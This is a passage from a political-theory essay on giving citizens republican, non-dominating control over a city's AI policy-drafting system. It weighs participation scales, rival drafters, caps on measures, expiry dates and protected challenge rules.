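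Aytac also opposes giving politicians control of the platforms' algorithms, because politicians could protect themselves by deciding what voters see. The elected version carries a similar risk. Representatives may set the drafter's goals, but they shouldn't also control the system that explains its measures to voters or the forums where people organise against those measures.

How far does control over the operator have to go? Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out a scale for the power that an organisation hands over to a democratic process:

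| Level | What the democratic process does | Applied to the wage rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The operator decides how to value time |
| 1 | Advises | A citizen panel objects, and the operator may ignore it |
| 2 | Decides, unless the organisation amends or vetoes the result | The panel's new rule applies unless the operator blocks it |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions | The operator must adopt the panel's rule |
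| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions | Any change to how the drafter values time triggers a panel |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes run | Citizens decide what triggers a panel and how it works |

At level 2, citizens write the instructions and the operator can veto them, the reverse of the model regime. The operator loses its discretion over an instruction only at level 3 or higher. But if the operator decides when to consult a panel, it can avoid asking about wages, so non-domination seems to require level 4 or 5 for the instructions that matter most. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't always better, since a badly informed or unrepresentative panel can bind everyone to a poor decision. They suggest that a decision could bind for a limited period, such as two years.

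Existing experiments are mostly near the bottom of the scale. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its model Claude. It used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles in training a model it released. The participants had some influence, but the company decided how much.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that outsiders can contest an AI company's decisions only if they can organise and have independent information, and if power inside and around the company is divided. They also argue that a body that can simply veto or dismiss has no formal incentive to explain itself. In late 2023, for example, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear and persuasive reasons. Staff threatened to resign, investors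 objected, and Altman returned.

A popular vote to replace the drafter would have the same defect. The operator would know that most people wanted the system gone, but not whether they objected to the wage rule, the road charge or the idea of using AI at all. The law could require anyone demanding replacement to give their reasons and the operator to answer those reasons before the vote.

People inside the operator's organisation can also act as a check if the operator can't easily remove them. Cohen and Suzor cite Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which the company dissolved after a change of owner, and suggest protecting such posts by statute. They add that governments can use their buying power to obtain binding commitments from AI suppliers. A city could require its supplier to report every retraining, keep old versions available for testing and help a successor take over. If affected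 citizens could enforce the contract themselves, it would protect them even when the city didn't want to complain.

### Rival drafters

Competition between drafters weakens the operator's hold over the agenda. Suppose driving into the centre is free now, the median voter would like a charge of £8, and a lone drafter proposes £15. The voter accepts because £15 is £7 from the charge she wants, while no charge is £8 from it. If a rival drafter can offer £10, she prefers that, and as the two compete for her vote, their proposals move towards £8.

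This works only if the rivals have different goals or an incentive to win. If one operator instructed both, it could have each propose £15. Models from different companies tend to share errors, so competition will probably correct a biased goal more reliably than a faulty traffic forecast. Aytac rejects market competition as a remedy for social media because it would split a shared public forum. That objection doesn't apply here, since the city ends up with one traffic policy however many systems compete to write it.

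Offering more than one plan makes more work for whoever has to choose. Voters can compare two plans directly, but with three or more, the order of the votes may decide the winner, so someone independent has to fix that order in advance.

### Limits on the number of measures

A monthly cap on published measures would keep measures from taking effect merely because nobody had time to read them. In the screening model used earlier, 100 measures, ten of them bad, were worth 71 points with citizen editing and 40 without it. If citizens and reviewers can examine only 100 measures a month and the operator publishes 200, the total is 71 + 40 = 111 points. A cap of 100 would reduce the total to 71, so the city would lose 40 points.

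On these figures, a cap improves policy only if the unread measures do more harm than good on average. If a bad measure loses 5 points and a good one gains 1, more than one in six unread measures would have to be bad. A republican has a reason to want the cap anyway, because citizens have no real control over the 100 measures that nobody read. In this example, freedom from domination means giving up 40 points a month.

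The operator could get around a cap by putting 20 subjects into one measure, so the cap also needs a single-subject rule. A cap also makes the choice of subjects matter more, because a measure on bus lanes may displace one on flooding. Reserving some places for drafts that citizens commission would help.

### Expiry dates

A bad measure can survive for decades because nobody challenges it. An expiry date makes the operator defend it again and lets people judge it by its results. Stockholm's congestion charge trial had an expiry date, but the charge then lapsed from the end of July 2006 until August 2007, and traffic almost returned to its old level.

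Renewals also take reviewers' time. If the operator publishes 100 measures a month and each lasts five years, from the sixth year reviewers face 100 renewals a month on top of the new measures, and the load keeps growing. It would make more sense to give expiry dates only to untested measures and those reviewers couldn't fully check.

Expiry dates can also worsen what citizens are left with if they reject a new policy. For example, disabled claimants whose benefit expires could get nothing if they refuse a worse one. At its expiry date, a measure should therefore give way to the previous policy or stay in force until voters accept a replacement.

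### Thresholds that vary with the stakes

Any single signature requirement will be too high for some challenges and too low for others. In a city of a million voters, a 5% rule means 50,000 signatures. If the road charge falls hardest on 8,000 disabled drivers, they can't reach that number even if all of them sign. The rule could instead let 800 of them challenge the charge before a citizen panel, while a referendum would still need 50,000 signatures. For a measure that the city can't undo, such as a dam, the rule could require approval by voters or representatives before it takes effect.

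Lower thresholds also help well-organised groups that lose out from a policy. The owners of city-centre car parks might bring repeated challenges to delay the charge, so a small group's petition should lead to a hearing but not suspend the measure. Reversing the default would delay good dams as well as bad ones, and some would never get built. A review body should decide how much is at stake in each measure, because the operator would be tempted to call the road charge a technical adjustment. But arguments over the body's classifications would add another stage to the process.

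### Protecting the rules of challenge

The obvious way to stop the operator from rewriting the rules for citizen challenges is to bar the drafter from proposing changes to signature requirements, deadlines, who may vote, or how review bodies are appointed and funded. Only elected representatives or a citizens' assembly could propose such changes, and passing them would require the broad supermajority that Pettit recommends for constitutional changes.

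Reviewers would need the power to stop any measure that weakens citizens' ability to challenge policy, whatever its stated subject. A list of forbidden subjects would miss ordinary measures that have this effect, such as a budget that halves the number of tribunal staff or a privacy rule that closes the records challengers rely on. The power also needs a limit, since almost any spending cut affects somebody's ability to complain, and reviewers might use it to protect their own budgets. A separate court could hear disputes over its use.

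Entrenchment also prolongs mistakes. Suppose the city requires 50,000 signatures and AI tools later make it possible to collect that many in an afternoon. Opponents could force a vote on every measure, and the city might spend years assembling the supermajority needed to raise the number. Reviewers could be allowed to adjust it in the meantime, provided the adjustment lapsed after a year and neither the operator nor its drafter had any part in making it.
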